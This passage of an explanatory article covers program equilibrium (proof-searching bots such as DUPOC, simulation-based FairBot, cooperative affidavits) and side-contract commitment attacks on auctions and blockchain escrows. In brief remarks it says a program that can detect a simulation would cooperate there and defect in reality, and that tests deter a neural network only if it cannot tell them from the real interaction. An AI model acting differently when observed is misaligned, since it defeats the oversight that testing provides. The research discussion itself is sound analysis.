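1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one.
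2. The system has now proved both Ψ and the condition that Ψ contains. Putting them together, it proves that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find this proof, and so they cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ says, so they amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The argument uses only one fact about the programs, that they cooperate once they find a proof of cooperation, and it never describes A's reasoning about B's reasoning about A. In the bounded version, every step uses some characters, and the assumption that checking takes few characters keeps step 1 within the length limit.

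Critch and colleagues admit that this explanation may not satisfy everyone, because Ψ has no obvious connection to what the programs do. The first of their ten open problems asks for a proof of Löb's theorem without Ψ. The whole proof would refer to itself, beginning with "This proof is a proof of C", instead of containing a sentence that refers to itself. *Open technical problem*, an online post that restates the challenge, argues that people would find this more natural, because human documents often refer to themselves and single sentences rarely do.

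Later work has shortened the argument without solving that problem. *Löb's Lemma* gives a six-line proof of Löb's theorem, but the proof relies on a lemma and still uses the self-referring sentence. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor to avoid both the sentence and the theorem, but to do so it changes the rule the agents follow.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma with a group of people. The group counts as trustworthy if a proof that everyone will cooperate would lead everyone to cooperate. Suppose the members cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy. Any proof that everyone cooperates is easy to turn into a proof that the group is trustworthy, which would lead the members to cooperate. The group is therefore trustworthy. The members can prove this by the same reasoning, so they cooperate.

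This argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. It also works for groups of three or more, and outsiders still can't exploit the members. But the members search for a proof of trustworthiness, whereas DUPOC searches for a proof of cooperation. The lemma therefore offers another way to design cooperative programs, but it doesn't provide the requested self-referring proof of Löb's theorem.

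### Programs that test a conditional

DUPOC needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A designer might prefer a weaker condition, that the opponent will cooperate if DUPOC does. Critch and colleagues call the resulting program CIMCIC, for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation":

```
CIMCIC(k), playing against X:
    if search(k, "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates with X,
                  then X cooperates with CIMCIC(k)") = "found":
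        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Nobody can exploit CIMCIC. If it cooperates, it has proved the conditional, and the "if" part is true, so the opponent cooperates too.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if the other does. Suppose there is a short proof that both cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the conditional that each program searches for, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. Both programs then find that proof and cooperate. Since a short proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate, the bounded theorem applies with *f*(*k*) = *k*/2, which leaves half of the search limit for the extra lines. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

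The paper also describes DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection"), a program meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it can prove that "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues proved that for large *k*, when DIMCID plays its own copy or CUPOD, both programs defect. They also wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

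Duclaux and colleagues found that this last claim is wrong. For large enough *k*, DIMCID defects against every program, because formal logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is also provable, whatever the opponent does, because its "if" part is false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. Since this implication is itself provable, it follows from Löb's theorem that DIMCID defects.

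The designer wanted to know what the opponent would do if DIMCID cooperated, but DIMCID can satisfy the written condition by defecting. The correction also solves another of the ten open problems, which was to determine what happens when DUPOC meets DIMCID. Both defect, because DIMCID defects and no opponent can exploit DUPOC.

CIMCIC uses the same kind of conditional but avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove CIMCIC's conditional, and CIMCIC cooperates when it finds a proof of that conditional. The original proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof.

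### Rewards for code that is easy to verify

DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can prove within its limit. Critch and colleagues call such cooperation "legible". An opponent of DUPOC gets:

- 2 if it cooperates and DUPOC can prove it,
- 1 if it defects,
- 0 if it cooperates but its code is too tangled for DUPOC to analyse.

A designer who expects to meet DUPOC therefore gains by writing a program that cooperates, but only if the code makes this easy to verify. A program that cooperates but whose code is too tangled to verify easily does worse than one that always defects.

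Critch proved that DUPOC cooperates with any opponent that is "G-fair", which roughly means that the opponent cooperates with every agent whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. The opponent can be quite unlike DUPOC. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that usually runs its opponent's code and copies the result, but with a small probability cooperates without running it, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. DUPOC can prove that if DUPOC cooperates, this program will too. Since DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will, such a proof would make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

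Legibility matters because DUPOC defects against any opponent it can't prove will cooperate, even one that would have cooperated. This makes DUPOC safe, but it can also lead DUPOC to exploit a cooperative opponent such as CUPOD.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. The obvious argument is by symmetry, since swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program's code into the other's, so they should take opposite actions. DUPOC can't be the cooperator, because CUPOD would then be exploiting it.

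They could not turn this symmetry argument into a proof, because swapping cooperation and defection changes the programs but not the proof system they use. Suppose the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1. The axioms treat 0 and 1 differently, so a proof about cooperation might be a few characters longer than the matching proof about defection. One program's search could then succeed while the other's narrowly failed, which would break the symmetry.

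Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. It has one symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Every symbol adds the same amount to the length of a proof. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Programs also needed special names, because a plain code number would stay the same when the actions inside the program were swapped.

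DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects against it. The swap turns each claim into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible. So both fail, and each program takes its default action, with DUPOC defecting and CUPOD cooperating.

This holds for every *k*. The result applies to one proof system, whereas the original conjecture covered any system that meets the paper's four assumptions.

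The table shows the payoffs for large *k*, with the row program's payoff first.

| | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **CUPOD** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | open | 1, 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 2, 2 | open | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **DIMCID** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

DUPOC is never a worse choice than the other three programs, whatever the opponent. CUPOD gets at most 1 in every match with a known result.

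Another open problem is when a population that includes DUPOCs will evolve until every program in it rewards legible cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues ran relevant simulations with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. A program's share of the population grew when it earned more than the average. From 1,000 random starting mixtures, every population reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in all of them and CUPOD in none.

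These results depend on which programs take part. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5% when the researchers added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except exact copies of DUPOC. Nobody has been able to determine the results of two matches, so the simulations assumed them. Under the opposite assumption, the share for the original eight programs was 95.9%. The simulations are evidence that DUPOC can spread in some populations, but they don't give a general condition for when it will.

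### Why some matches remain undecided

The undecided matches are all difficult because, while a program that finds a proof can show it to anyone, there may be no equally short way to show that a search has failed.

Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that searches for a proof, up to a length limit, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If there were a proof within the limit, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So the program defects, but no proof of this fits within the limit. Proving that a search failed can thus take more characters than the search allowed.

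This matters whenever one program's default action is what the other program needs to prove. For example, the troll program that targets CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is an exact copy of CUPOD, so it cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove within *k* characters that the troll's own *k*-character search fails.

Whether such proofs fit within DUPOC's limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. For any particular *n*, a sound system can prove the statement "no proof of at most *n* characters ends in a contradiction", if necessary by checking every text of up to *n* characters. Nobody knows whether this statement always has a proof only about *n* characters long. Duclaux and colleagues show that it would if, for example, the troll's cooperation had a proof within DUPOC's limit.

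The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC, one of the original ten problems, depends on the same question. If CIMCIC can prove its conditional, both cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues narrowed the outcome to these three possibilities, and nobody has ruled any of them out.

DUPOC cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could safely exploit them. This helps those programs survive, and programs that always defect can then easily exploit them. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. The original PrudentBot had no limit on its proof search, and Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version exists.

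Duclaux and colleagues have constructed a version of PrudentBot with bounded proof searches. It defects against a program that always cooperates, as intended, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with its own copy or with DUPOC. DUPOC defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PrudentBot has to prove that failure. The unbounded PrudentBot could do so by using a stronger proof system for this check. When searches are bounded, a stronger system is not enough, because the proof must also fit within the limit. If no short enough proof exists, PrudentBot defects against its own copy and both get a payoff of 1.

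The last of the ten problems involves a similar difficulty. It adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The aim is a program that tries for mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, and encroaches only if both attempts fail. The second search has to account for the failure of the first, and Critch and colleagues did not see how to apply the bounded theorem there.

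### Running the programs

All these results describe what the programs would do, but the search as written is too slow to be practical. Critch and colleagues' code builds its texts from Python's 100 printable characters, which gives 10²⁰ texts of exactly ten characters. They point out that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

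They therefore asked for a version of DUPOC, written in a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs), that could play against its copy on an ordinary computer, and they expected this to be possible. The Lean project comes close, but it doesn't run the programs' searches. Duclaux and colleagues call running them "computationally impractical" and instead proved what each program would do, with AI agents writing most of the code. These proofs settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs.

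Supplying a proof in advance works only if the proof suits both programs, and its details depend on how each designer wrote the code. Designers could agree on a standard format to make verification fast, but the stricter the format, the closer they are to having to agree on the exact text again. Critch and colleagues leave open how much two DUPOCs could differ and still cooperate quickly.

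## Do these results hold beyond programs that search for proofs?

DUPOC always takes the same action against the same opponent, but real agents are often less predictable. Critch and colleagues therefore analyse a randomised version, PDUPOC, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*; otherwise it defects.

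If there is a short proof that PDUPOC cooperates with its copy with probability at least *q*, then it does so. Löb's theorem turns this implication into a proof that it cooperates with that probability, as it did for DUPOC. For large *k*, each copy therefore fails to cooperate with probability 1 − *q*. In the worst case the two never fail together, so both cooperate with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. The theorem requires *q* to be at least 0.5, because the bound would otherwise be negative. With *q* = 0.95, the bound is 0.9. If the two programs randomize independently, the probability that both cooperate is *q*², or about 0.90.

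With the same payoffs as before, each copy gets 1.95 on average. A designer can't gain by submitting a program that defects more often, because PDUPOC would then fail to find a proof and would defect, so that program would get at most 1.

Critch and colleagues take the theorem as a sign that their results don't depend on the rigidity of logic, but it supports a narrower claim, because only the action is random and the proof about it is still exact. PDUPOC needs a proof that its opponent cooperates at least 95% of the time. An agent with imperfect information is more likely to be 95% sure that its opponent will cooperate than to have such a proof, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

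### Running the opponent's code

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. It is known as the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

```
ε-grounded FairBot, playing against X:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run X against ε-grounded FairBot
        copy X's action
```

When two copies meet, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Each run stops the chain with probability ε, so the chain lasts 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

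Unlike DUPOC, ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. A program that always defects against it gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. When ε is 0.05, that averages 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium if ε is at most ½.

Simulation's main advantage is that it works on code nobody understands. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but another program can still run the network. Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that CIMCIC and DUPOC both cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot if proof searches have no length limit. PrudentBot does too if it is slightly modified to accept an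 opponent that defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε instead of always.

The simulated program must not be able to detect that it is in a simulation. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Adding a third player can make the simulations go on forever. Suppose each program stops at once with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending.

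Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players' programs, but removes one or more numbers from the start of the sequence it passes to them. Every simulated program therefore has a lower count than the program that runs it, and the process ends. The number of simulations can still grow so fast that the average running time is infinite. But most of the simulations are duplicates, and if the programs store and reuse results, the average time is at most a polynomial in 1/ε.

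With shared random numbers, these programs can support any outcome that gives each player more than its security level, including outcomes that need a joint coin toss. Without them, some outcomes are out of reach. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces:

- If all cooperate, each gets 10.
- If some defect and the rest cooperate, up to two defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
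- If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each. One pirate who hires a lawyer alone cannot stop a defector.

Two pirates must act together to punish a defector by hiring a lawyer. If their programs randomize independently, one may detect a defection in its simulations while the other misses it. A pirate who defects three-quarters of the time against the paper's programs gets more than 10.6 on average. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on halting, programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain the equal split of 10 without shared randomness. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain it, so simulation rules out some outcomes, but it tolerates differences in code.

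### Is proof search too slow?

Oesterheld has also argued that simulation is more efficient than an exhaustive proof search. Critch and colleagues reply that proof can be faster if both programs start with a ready-made proof of mutual cooperation. Checking that proof takes time proportional to its length, and it replaces the whole chain of reasoning the programs would otherwise do about each other.

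The reply works for matches that end in cooperation. But the designers cannot drop the search and keep only the check, because the argument from Löb's theorem relies on DUPOC finding a proof whenever one exists within its limit. If the opponent will defect, there is no proof of cooperation to supply, and DUPOC as written must finish its search before it takes its default action.

Nor does anyone know how long the supplied proof would be, so designers can't yet budget for the computation needed to check it.

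### What a learned system would need

According to Critch and colleagues, the theorems rely on three features of an agent's reasoning:

- Its language for beliefs can represent numbers and computable functions, and can introduce and expand abbreviations.
- It has a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs.
- Its language can also describe those derivations and what they cost in time or space.

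They consider these to be features of general intelligence, since a reasoner that lacked one would become more powerful by acquiring it. Current language models can work with all three. For example, the AI agents in Duclaux and colleagues' Lean project wrote proofs about the lengths of other proofs.

Besides being able to reason in this way, the agent must cooperate whenever it concludes that its opponent will, and the opponent must be able to verify this from the agent's code. A few lines of code establish both points for DUPOC, whereas a neural network's weights don't establish either one. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their "toy programs" to large language models, and they expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, to help.

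Learned systems also tend to estimate probabilities where DUPOC would look for a proof. As a theory of such estimates, Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns a changing probability to each unproved statement. An agent could then gradually become more confident that its opponent will cooperate. But the online post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* warns that agents that predict instead of proving lose the form of cooperation that Löb's theorem made possible.

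The post discusses a replacement, NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. NicerBot is not a best reply to itself. If it adds 0.05 to its estimate, an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time makes NicerBot cooperate every time. The opponent then averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05, which is more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

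Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues give more encouraging evidence about partial information. Each program received a signal about its opponent's identity and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

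These figures come from the same eight programs as the earlier simulations and depend on the same assumptions about two undecided matches. If those assumptions are reversed, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. Partial information also removes DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation, because the real opponent may not be among the programs the signal suggests.

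The kind of information a signal reveals matters more than the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, and neither randomizes over programs, the only stable outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a neural network on sample inputs has this weakness, since the network may behave differently on other inputs. Tests can deter defection only if the network cannot distinguish them from the real interaction.

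### A cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues also suggest applying the idea to human organizations. Two organizations, A and B, first change their policies, culture and staff so that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives of each then inspect the other and record what they find. Finally, both sign a "cooperative affidavit", with the records attached, which makes this argument:

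1. The document and its records are a self-evident and self-fulfilling prediction that A and B will cooperate.
2. Members of both organizations can read them, so they can tell that the other organization will cooperate.
3. Each organization's policies and culture lead it to cooperate once it reaches that conclusion.
4. Therefore both will cooperate.

The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalties. It is meant to trigger policies that the organizations have already adopted.

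The affidavit's first step assumes its conclusion. Löb's theorem shows that mutual cooperation between two DUPOCs nevertheless has an ordinary proof. But the affidavit follows the pattern of the self-referring proof that Critch and colleagues asked for and nobody has yet found, so its reasoning has not been shown to work for programs.

In the second step, a program checks a proof mechanically, but people can read a document and still not be convinced. A's managers have a reason to doubt the prediction if they suspect that B's managers doubt it.

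The third step is the weakest part of the analogy. DUPOC's code guarantees that step, but for an organization it is a claim about how people will behave when they have a reason to do the opposite. Once A is sure that B will cooperate, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. The inspectors would have to establish that A's managers will cooperate anyway. If the managers can change their minds unnoticed, the theorem about undetectable changes suggests that both sides will defect.

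Written policies are also easy to imitate. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled an early programming tournament in which entrants checked their opponents' code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

Some organizations cooperate only because they know too little about each other to predict defection, much like CUPOD with a small search limit. If they reveal their inner workings, each may conclude that the other will defect, and defect for that reason. Critch and colleagues therefore advise organizations that are about to become more transparent, deliberately or not, to consider first replacing CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones.

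The theorems support this advice for copies of the programs with large search limits. When the limits are too small to find any proof, the results reverse: two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect. An organization that changes its policies long before it opens its books could therefore end cooperation that was working. It could avoid this by having the new policy take effect on the day of disclosure, but DUPOC-like organizations will still defect if the books reveal too little.

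### Did the prediction cause the outcome?

Social scientists have long studied predictions that make themselves true. In a currency crisis, a standard example, investors who expect a currency to lose value sell it, and their selling can force the devaluation they expected. Critch and colleagues cite work by the economist Maurice Obstfeld on when such crises can be purely self-fulfilling. They note that economists usually model these events with repeated interactions, or assume an equilibrium without explaining how the players know each other's strategies. Readable source code explains how players can know this, even if they interact only once.

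They also quote Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1996 that the currency crises of that decade supported the self-fulfilling account less strongly than some researchers had argued. Krugman thought it would generally be very hard to tell crises that need not have happened from those that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable.

Any test of the affidavit would have the same difficulty establishing cause. Two organizations that sign it and cooperate might have cooperated anyway. If two others open their books and then stop cooperating, the books may have revealed existing plans to defect. For two CUPODs, the cause is clear because changing only the search limit changes the outcome, whereas economists cannot rerun a currency crisis with different investor expectations.

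## How can a participant rewrite the game by committing first?

The lopsided mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gave A almost all the gain from cooperation. A can get the same result without a mediator by deploying a binding contract before B does. Suppose A's contract defects unless B commits to cooperate. If B commits, the contract defects with probability 0.49 and otherwise cooperates. The average payoffs are the same as under the mediator, 2.49 for A and 1.02 for B. B commits because it would get at most 1 by refusing.

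Anyone can deploy a contract on a blockchain, so participants in a shared mechanism can bring contracts that its designer never considered. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, call these side contracts. Designers usually assume that participants can make only the moves listed in the mechanism's rules. If participants can also bind themselves in advance, the equilibrium can change even if the mechanism's code has no bug. Landis and Schwartzbach give ransomware as a familiar example of binding oneself in advance. The program encrypts a victim's files and releases them only for a payment.

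### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg modelled a market in which a dominant firm, the leader, commits to a strategy, and another firm, the follower, sees it and responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that earns it the most, given that the follower will play a best reply. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule that sets its response to each strategy the follower might choose. The leader can then punish the follower for choosing the wrong strategy, as A does with its contract.

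Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, extend this to any number of contracts. They represent a game as a tree in which each node belongs to the player whose turn it is, each branch is a move, and each leaf lists the payoffs. Without contracts, players reason backwards from the leaves and assume that everyone will choose their best branch at every node. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats.

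*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the model with a small game. Player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1 or keep it. Player 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation, which would be terrible for both. Because player 1 would never do so, player 2 keeps the coin.

Now player 1 gets a contract move at the start, which lets it cut branches from its own nodes. Player 1 cuts the peaceful branch at the node that follows "player 2 keeps the coin", leaving only annihilation. So player 2 hands over the coin, and player 1 never has to carry out the threat.

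A cut must leave at least one move at every remaining node, and it can't depend on anything its owner won't know when moving. To find the equilibrium, one replaces the contract move with an ordinary node that has one branch for every possible cut, and reasons backwards through this larger tree. If several players have contracts, one expands the last contract first. The player with the first contract can therefore make its cuts depend on all the later contracts. One contract gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, and a contract for each of two players gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

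Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the first contract needs only to check whether another player has deployed exactly the contract it demands. It does not have to understand what later contracts do, which no program can determine in general. Comparing texts, which allowed two players to cooperate in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, is also enough for coercion.

### Two vendors and a buyer

In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) apply the model to blockchain trading through an analogy with vendors who sell popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. Each vendor represents the producer of one of the next blocks, buying a popsicle represents getting a trade into a block, and the popsicle's price represents what that producer takes from the trader.

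A buyer who values a popsicle at 1 can buy from either of two vendors. The buyer reaches vendor 1 first. Walking on to vendor 2 takes time, which reduces any gain from buying there by, say, a tenth.

Without contracts, competition favours the buyer. If both vendors charged 1, either could win the sale by charging slightly less, so they would undercut each other until vendor 2 charged 0. The buyer could then get 0.9 from vendor 2, so vendor 1 could charge at most 0.1, leaving the buyer with 0.9. If walking on cost nothing, both prices would fall to 0 and the buyer would keep everything.

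Now suppose that vendor 1 has the first contract, vendor 2 the second and the buyer the last. With two vendors, vendor 1's contract is:

```
if vendor 2 commits to any price other than 1:
    charge 0
else if the buyer commits to buying from vendor 1
        and making a side payment of 1:
    charge 0
else:
    charge 1
```

- **The first condition deters vendor 2 from competing.** If vendor 2 charges less than 1, vendor 1 gives its popsicles away. The buyer then gets 1 from vendor 1 and at most 0.9 from vendor 2, so vendor 2 sells nothing. It also sells nothing if it charges 1, so it has no reason to undercut.
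- **The second condition collects the money.** A buyer who accepts gets a popsicle worth 1 and pays 1 on the side, which leaves 0.
- **The last line removes the buyer's alternative.** A buyer who refuses faces a price of 1 at both vendors and again ends up with 0.

Compliance is therefore an equilibrium, in which vendor 1 gets 1 and everyone else gets nothing. Vendor 1 prefers a side payment to a price of 1 because the usual ways of extracting a trade's value waste part of it.

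Vendor 2 and the buyer comply here only because refusing would leave them no better off. Vendor 1 can make complying better than refusing at little cost. If it asks for a side payment of 0.98 and passes 0.01 to vendor 2, the buyer gains 0.02 and vendor 2 gains 0.01, and both would lose these gains by refusing. Vendor 1 still keeps 0.97. If there were too many vendors to pay, the contract could pay one chosen at random.

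### Turning an auction into a lottery

Bidders in an auction can use such a contract against the seller. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies auctions of several identical items, such as places in a block. Each bidder wants one item, the highest bidders win and pay what they bid, and ties are broken at random. Everyone knows how much each bidder values an item.

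Suppose three buyers compete for two items, and Buyers 1, 2 and 3 value an item at 5, 8 and 12 respectively. Buyer 1 won't bid more than 5, so the others win by bidding slightly above 5, and the seller collects about 10.

Buyer 3 now deploys the first contract. If the other two commit to bidding the smallest unit of currency, buyer 3 bids two units. Otherwise it bids slightly above 5, as it would have done anyway. If both comply, buyer 3 is sure to get an item, and the other two enter a lottery for the second one. Buyer 2 prefers this because a half chance of 8 is worth 4, and it would otherwise get only 3. Buyer 1 also prefers it because it would otherwise get nothing.

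Buyer 1 could also lead the attack by threatening to bid slightly above 8, which is more than the item is worth to it. If it carried out the threat, buyer 2 would lose and buyer 3 would pay about 8, so both prefer the lottery.

| Expected gain | Ordinary auction | Buyer 3 leads | Buyer 1 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer 1 (values item at 5)** | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| **Buyer 2 (values item at 8)** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
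| **Buyer 3 (values item at 12)** | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| **Seller** | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

When buyer 3 leads, every buyer gains at the seller's expense. When buyer 1 leads, buyer 3 is worse off than in the ordinary auction but complies because the alternative is even worse. The total gain also falls from 20 to 18.5 or 15, because the lottery can give an item to someone who values it less.

With more buyers, the attacker can guarantee items to some of them and hold a lottery among the rest. Suppose *n* buyers compete for *m* items at an ordinary price of *p*, and the contract guarantees items to *k* buyers, including the attacker. The remaining buyers each win the lottery with probability (*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*). One who values the item at *v* complies if

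*v*(*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) > *v* − *p*, which is the same as *v*/*p* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*).

The attack therefore needs valuations that are fairly close together. Buyers with exceptionally high valuations would rather pay the auction price, so the attacker gives them the guaranteed items. The attacker can also set items aside for buyers who don't know about the contract and bid as usual.

According to Landis and Schwartzbach, the attack almost always works in large auctions if valuations are uniformly distributed and buyers outnumber items by less than 53%. For Pareto distributions, in which most valuations are low and a few are very high, the limit depends on the shape of the distribution and is at most about 69%.

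With uniform valuations, though, the attack has almost no margin. Suppose 150 buyers, with valuations of 1, 2, 3, ..., 150, compete for 100 items. The price is about 50. If the top buyer leads, the next one expects 149 − 50 = 99 from the auction and 149 × 99/149 = 99 from the lottery, so is indifferent between them. Guaranteeing items to more of the top buyers doesn't help, because the next one down is also indifferent. Success therefore depends on small irregularities in the valuations, which the attacker would have to know.

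The attack also works when winners pay the highest losing bid. It works on Ethereum too, where users pay a base fee that the protocol destroys and a tip that goes to the block producer. Users still pay the base fee under the attack, but the producer loses nearly all the tips.

Several assumptions favour the attacker:

- **Buyers care only about their average gain.** A cautious buyer 2 might prefer a certain 3 to half a chance of 8.
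- **The seller can't respond.** A seller who could also commit might refuse all bids below a minimum.
- **Each buyer enters the lottery once.** Bids are almost free, so an anonymous buyer could enter under many names. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) proves a related result for groups of colluding bidders in second-price auctions. If the member with the highest valuation wins and the group divides the gains from collusion, members can profit by using false identities.

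### Two escrows with the same purpose

A mechanism is Stackelberg resilient if side contracts don't change its equilibrium payoffs. To test this, Landis and Schwartzbach give every participant a contract move and compare the equilibria with those of the original game. The payoffs must be the same regardless of the order of the contracts.

They apply the test to two escrows, which are contracts that hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed the first one for digital goods. In a slightly simplified version, it works like this:

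1. The seller publishes a hash of the item, a short code that identifies the file, and pays a deposit.
2. The buyer pays the price and an equal deposit.
3. The seller submits a file.
4. If the buyer accepts it, the seller receives the price and both get their deposits back. If the buyer disputes it, the contract compares the file with the hash. Whoever was wrong loses their deposit, and the price goes to the other party.

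Suppose the item is worth 15 to the buyer, the price is 10 and each deposit is 3. Without side contracts, the seller delivers, the buyer accepts, and the buyer gains 5. A seller with the first side contract can commit to deliver the right file if the buyer commits to dispute it, and to send a wrong file otherwise. The buyer then gains 0 by refusing, since it gets a refund, but 15 − 10 − 3 = 2 by complying, since it gets the item and loses the price and the deposit. The buyer therefore agrees to make a false complaint.

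The seller gets 10 either way, so it has no financial reason to do this. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that participants who are indifferent choose whatever is worse for the others. The attack in this version fails if the deposit is more than 5, because the buyer would then lose by complying. Landis and Schwartzbach say the attack works for a deposit of any size in the full version, which also lets participants submit garbage.

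Schwartzbach designed the second escrow, in which an oracle settles disputes. The oracle here is an arbitrator that is sometimes wrong. The buyer first pays only the price. To dispute delivery, the buyer must add a deposit, and the seller can then either give in or match the deposit and go to the arbitrator. The winner gets their deposit back and the price.

With the same item and price, deposits of 10, and an arbitrator that is wrong 10% of the time, a seller that forced a false complaint and contested it would gain 10 with probability 0.9 and lose its deposit with probability 0.1. Its average gain would be 8, less than the 10 from an honest sale. The threat is also too weak, because a buyer who complied would lose 3 on average, while one who refused and took the non-delivery to the arbitrator would lose only 2. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this escrow is resilient for any order of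 contracts. Its protection depends on the arbitrator being right more often than not.

### How hard is it to check a mechanism?

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two-player games in which both players can see all earlier moves. It works upwards from the leaves of the game tree and records which outcomes the leader can bring about. The leader can force the follower to accept an outcome if it can threaten another that the follower likes less. The running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of leaves. Running the method once with each player as leader shows whether the game is resilient.

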